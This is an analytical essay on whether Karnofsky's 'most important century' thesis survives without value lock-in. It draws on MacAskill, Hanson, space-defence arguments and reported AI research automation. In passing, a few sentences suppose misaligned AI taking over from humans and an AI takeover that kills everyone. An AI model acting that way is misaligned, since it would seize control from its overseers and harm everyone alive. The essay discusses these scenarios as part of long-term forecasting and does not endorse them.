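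These results don't transfer easily to the settlements Karnofsky and MacAskill had in mind, which would be in neighbouring star systems. The defender's advantage comes largely from distance. The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, and defenders would have less than six months' warning of a projectile crossing that gap at 90% of light speed. A laser's aim would be about eight years out of date, which is still long enough for a moving habitat to get out of the way, but not for a planet to do so.

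Closer to Earth, attackers may have the advantage. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that advances in military technology, moving and supplying spacecraft, and tracking objects in space favour attack and make conflict more likely. He thinks the US Space Force could offset this by prioritising defensive technology and tactics. Millidge also says a young galactic civilization could be highly vulnerable to a first strike. Settlements would therefore be easiest to conquer in their early years, when a society trying to lock itself in would most need protection.

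The best defence would also keep any capital from governing closely. Wiblin's safest civilization takes its stars apart and scatters the material among billions of habitats on random, shifting orbits, so nobody could destroy it easily. A ruler would have to trust copies of the same AI system to enforce the same rules in every habitat, without being able to check on most of them for thousands of years.

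Stone disagrees that defence wins in the end, because he expects destructive technology to outgrow any possible defence. His main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and tear matter apart. He guesses a 50% chance that physics allows it. He also thinks self-replicating machines that hunt down life are certainly possible, and gives a 75% chance that they could end a galactic civilization.

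These are personal guesses about destruction rather than conquest. Somebody who wanted territory would gain nothing from vacuum decay. But a threat of this kind could lead to lock-in. One safeguard Stone considers is a network of aligned superintelligent AIs that observes all activity in the galaxy, though he recognizes its obvious downsides. A network with that much control could probably end competition too.

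### Competition from aliens

Hanson had another reason to doubt that competition could end for good. He wrote that "forever just isn't at issue here", because even a single power that dominated Earth's civilization for a very long time would have to compete with "grabby" aliens in roughly a billion years. "Grabby" is his word for civilizations that expand and take over the space around them.

This limits how long lock-in could last much more than how much it would matter. A regime that fell after a billion years would still come close to lock-in in Karnofsky's sense, and would have lasted about 200,000 times as long as recorded history. MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if something wiped out all life on Earth.

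Contact with aliens might not bring much competition. They would come from far away, and Millidge's argument for defence is strongest across such distances. Wiblin expects a stable patchwork, with each galaxy belonging to whoever settled it first. But that outcome assumes defenders who have no technology left to invent, stay alert and spread out. A regime that had banned new technology to keep its AIs' values from drifting might face the aliens with weapons a billion years out of date.

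## Does the thesis survive without lock-in?

In the November essay, Karnofsky considered a scenario that drops lock-in but keeps the rest of his argument. AI automates science this century, research accelerates explosively, and digital people, misaligned AI or something equally unfamiliar takes over from humans. Billions of years of unpredictable events follow. Karnofsky thought this would still be the most important century for humanity, because it would be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very unlike them.

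### Two meanings of "most important"

Karnofsky means two things by "most important century", as he explains in a supplementary post on Cold Takes. The transition claim is that this century is the most important for humanity, because humans will stop being the main force in world events. The stability claim is that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because whatever replaces humans will lock in its values. Only the transition claim survives without lock-in.

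The transition claim is only about humans. Karnofsky noted that some past century may have been the most important for chimpanzees, perhaps the one in which humans began to emerge, and that some future century may be the most important for whatever comes after humans.

Karnofsky attached rough probabilities to both claims. Besides his two-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2100, he saw at least a 50% chance that the transition would follow soon afterwards and, if it did, at least a 50% chance that the new main force in the world would be able to create a stable, galaxy-wide civilization. Multiplying these gives at least a one-in-three chance of the transition and at least a one-in-six chance of the transition and stability together. Since he counted stability only in futures where the transition had already happened, giving up lock-in lowers the stakes but doesn't make his title any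 less likely to be right in at least one sense.

How much the thesis weakens without lock-in depends on how long the effects of this century's choices would last. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky said he expected the long-run effects of ordinary good works, such as giving out bed nets, mostly to "wash out" once transformative AI arrived. Without lock-in, the same could happen to efforts to shape the transition. People might set good conditions for the first digital people, whose successors might rearrange everything a few centuries later. Karnofsky thought the starting conditions could have lasting effects, because the first digital people could copy themselves and work far faster than humans could follow. This view doesn't require lock-in, but it still assumes that early choices have lasting effects.

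MacAskill raised a related problem in his 2025 essay for Forethought. Many people who doubt that anyone can influence the distant future make an exception for preventing human extinction. But an AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilization. Someone who thinks it hopeless to predict whether one civilization will turn out better than another therefore has no long-term reason to prefer the human one. They would still have a reason to prevent a takeover, because it could kill everyone alive at the time. So the transition can be urgent without lock-in, but more of the urgency has to come from what happens to the people who live through it.

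### Why automation was the weaker point

Karnofsky ranked lock-in below the problem of full automation because incomplete automation threatens both the claim that a transition will happen this century and the claim that its results could be locked in. If AI doesn't speed up research very much, there may be no such transition, and so nothing to lock in.

The objection is that AI might automate 99% of what scientific progress requires and leave the rest to humans. AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for regulators. Suppose research steps happen one after another, and AI makes 99% of the work instantaneous. The remaining 1% takes as long as before, so research becomes at most 100 times faster. If AI could do only 90% of the work, the limit would be ten times. Even a tenfold increase would be extraordinary, but it would fall far short of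 the acceleration that could make a few months' lead equivalent to centuries of research at the earlier pace.

Karnofsky accepted the objection as "about right as stated" and agreed that he had not explained how such extreme automation could come about. He replied that automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, since each would help make more of the others. On the podcast, he called bottlenecks the best criticism of the whole thesis. He also said there that taking the cap off a water bottle might be among the hardest tasks to automate, because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. That slow progress is a problem for his reply, which relies on robots to do the mining and manufacturing.

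By late 2026, AI was doing a large share of the work in AI research, though people still directed it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the humans. People still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*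 similarly describes AI systems doing a growing share of AI development, but says they are "not there yet" on designing and building their own successors.

Hours of agent time measure effort, not progress. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, which is what would happen if the objection is right. The human share of the work could still keep shrinking, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But AI research is a favourable case for automation because most of it happens on computers, and Karnofsky's feedback loop would need similar progress in mines and factories.

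### Three long-run futures

Karnofsky also argued that the possibility of lock-in could make this century the most important one even if lock-in never happened. He divided the long-run future into three categories.

In "full discretionary lock-in", a government or coalition keeps whatever features of its society it chooses in place indefinitely. This can happen only if nearly every source of change disappears and those in power want to lock something in.

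In the "predictable competitive dynamics" scenario, societies control everything about their environment except the threat of attack from one another. Nobody chooses the outcome, but competition steadily favours the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings, until they populate most of the galaxy. These beings may do little except strive for resources. Karnofsky thought Hanson's economy of constantly working digital people was one such future. If Hanson is right that competition would prevent lock-in, people today could still roughly predict what sort of beings would exist for a very long time.

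In "true dynamism", the future stays free and unpredictable. Karnofsky suggested that people might have to preserve this deliberately, by preventing the other two outcomes and enforcing some diversity and even randomness.

Karnofsky then imagined that the three futures are equally likely today and that dynamism wins. In this scenario, later events are enormously interesting and consequential. He would still say that, in an important sense, the establishment of dynamism was the most important development of all time, because there had been a two-in-three chance that one of the other futures would shape the galaxy instead.

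This measures a century's importance partly by what could have happened in it but didn't. By the same reasoning, the most important day of someone's life might be the day a car just missed them. That standard would be odd in a biography, but it makes sense for the intended readers of Karnofsky's series, who are deciding where to put their efforts and need to know when the most is at risk.

A bigger difficulty is that equal odds could mean either that people's choices this century will settle the outcome or only that nobody knows what it will be. For example, whether space settlements are easier to defend than to attack depends largely on physics and engineering. If attack is easier, competition may continue whatever anyone does now.

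This difficulty is most serious for the competitive future. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson accused MacAskill of mixing up two very different ways for values to stop changing. A single power could take over and impose its values, or competition in a stable universe could gradually make the "fittest" values the most common. Competition could lead to the same values from many different starting points, in which case the outcome would be predictable but this century would have had no special influence on it. In a later essay for Forethought, MacAskill deals with this by counting an effect as path-dependent only if it could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently. Karnofsky's argument needs the same condition for all three futures.

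### Can dynamism last without lock-in?

The thesis also requires the choice among the three futures to last. Suppose people's efforts this century move one percentage point of probability from lock-in to dynamism. If dynamism would last a billion years, those efforts add ten million expected years of it. But dynamic societies keep getting chances to lock in. If the chance is 1% per century, dynamism lasts 10,000 years on average, and the same efforts add only 100 expected years. The century in which lock-in happened would then have a better claim to be the most important.

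Even delaying lock-in could be valuable, because people would have longer to decide what, if anything, to make permanent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open by delaying events that could force civilization onto one path, and its suggestions include preventing autocracy after AGI. Delaying such events is a more modest aim than keeping the future open for billions of years.

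Preventing lock-in forever would require a safeguard that never failed, which would itself be a limited form of lock-in. For example, Karnofsky suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast a rule against one person ever holding all the power. Patel had asked whether he would lock in a reasonably good future without dynamism, or guarantee dynamism without knowing that the result would be good. Karnofsky declined to choose in such an unrealistic hypothetical, but he wanted to keep options open.

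MacAskill calls the need for some limited lock-in the "lock-in paradox" in *What We Owe the Future*. In a passage quoted in Hanson's review, he argues that a completely hands-off approach would fail because ideologies that produced great military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others. He thinks certain forms of free speech would be crucial so that better moral ideas could spread. In another passage, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he writes that if lock-in is going to happen either way, people should push for open-minded and "morally exploratory" values over narrow-minded ones.

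Karnofsky's rule sounds easier to enforce than an ideology, but it would allow two people to share all the power, or one person to rule through a council of loyal copies. A broader rule could forbid these arrangements, but someone would have to decide what counts as sharing power or being independent. Those judgments could drift over a billion years, just as the interpretation of an ideology could.

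A society could also protect dynamism through many institutions instead of one permanent rule. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting institutions that could prevent empires and sustain cultural diversity. It argues that societies can have lasting pluralism without permanent war. Unlike a fixed rule, such institutions could adapt to new threats. They might protect dynamism for a very long time if they kept reducing the yearly chance of lock-in and never had a lapse that let it happen.

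The three-futures argument therefore requires lock-in to be possible, but not to happen. If no technology could make anything about a society permanent, nobody could permanently protect dynamism either. The world might keep changing for billions of years, but only because nobody could stop it. People this century would not have chosen that future, so only the transition claim would remain.

### What makes one century more important than another?

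One critic of the series objected that Karnofsky neither defines importance as a quantity that can be compared across centuries nor states a test that a century must pass to be the most important. The critic also complained that he mixes his definitions with the arguments for them. The transition claim, for instance, describes the most important century "due to" the transition, so the definition already includes the reason for thinking this century special. Because the terms are so loose, readers can adjust the claim to fit whichever arguments they find convincing.

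The criticism is partly right. Both claims describe events that people could recognise if they happened, such as digital people coming to outnumber and outproduce humans. But "most important" is a comparison, and neither definition gives a way to compare this century with, say, one in which people began to farm. Karnofsky comes closest in a footnote on Cold Takes, where he grants that earlier centuries will also affect the world after the transition, but says that their effects were highly chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of actions taken close to it. This suggests that the most important century is the one in which people have the most predictable influence on what follows, but he never states this criterion or estimates that influence for any other century.

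The critic also thought Karnofsky had dealt badly with the low starting odds. If civilization lasts for billions of years, it will contain tens of millions of centuries, so the chance that a randomly chosen one is the most important is below one in ten million. Karnofsky had discussed this objection himself, replying that if humanity is likely to launch a stable galactic civilization within the next 100,000 years, the chance that any particular century is the crucial one is about one in 1,000. That was still about 100 times lower than his own estimate. He tried to close the gap by pointing to unusual features of the present, such as the world economy having grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. The critic answered that an unusual century isn't necessarily an important one, and that Karnofsky had not shown how these features raise the odds. Karnofsky's reply also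 assumes that the civilization is *stable*, so it gives less support to a version of the thesis without lock-in.

Karnofsky wrote that he chose the series' title largely as a "wake-up call", and that he would still consider the series "importantly right" if the general picture was right but the title was wrong. The critic saw this as a way to avoid being held to a definite claim. The position is reasonable for someone trying to draw attention to a neglected risk, but it means that the thesis's survival depends on whether "the thesis" means the title or the warning. The warning that advanced AI could soon transform the world doesn't depend on lock-in.

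### What the later estimates measure

Karnofsky put the chance of lock-in, given transformative AI, at 25% to 50%, though he admitted he had made these numbers up. The low end matches the series, where he gave the stability claim at least a 25% chance if something like PASTA arrived this century. If transformative AI has a two-in-three chance of arriving by 2100, his range implies an overall chance of lock-in of roughly 17% to 33%.

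In 2025, MacAskill wrote for Forethought that he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. He gives no calculation for the figure and says he isn't confident that the events that would cause the fall will occur.

The similarity between "a third" and Karnofsky's range is a coincidence. Karnofsky was estimating the chance of an event. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, as the average squared distance from their mean. Suppose that the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The mean is 50 and the variance is 2,500. There are at least two ways for this century to reduce the expected variance by a third:

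- There is a one-in-three chance that events settle the outcome completely, and otherwise nobody learns anything. The variance falls to zero in a third of cases and stays at 2,500 in the rest, for an average of about 1,667.
- Events settle nothing, but they are certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other. The variance is then about 1,667 in every case.

The chance of a settled outcome is one in three in the first example and zero in the second, so MacAskill's figure can't be converted into a probability of lock-in. The figure also includes extinction and AI takeover, and it covers the whole century, including the possibility that AGI never arrives.

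His own example is closer to the second kind. He supposes that either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligent AI is created. The winner's system of government might later change dramatically, so this would not be lock-in in Karnofsky's sense, but which country won could still affect how good the distant future was likely to be. If so, part of the stability claim's importance would survive, because this century could influence life for billions of years without making any ruler or ideology permanent.
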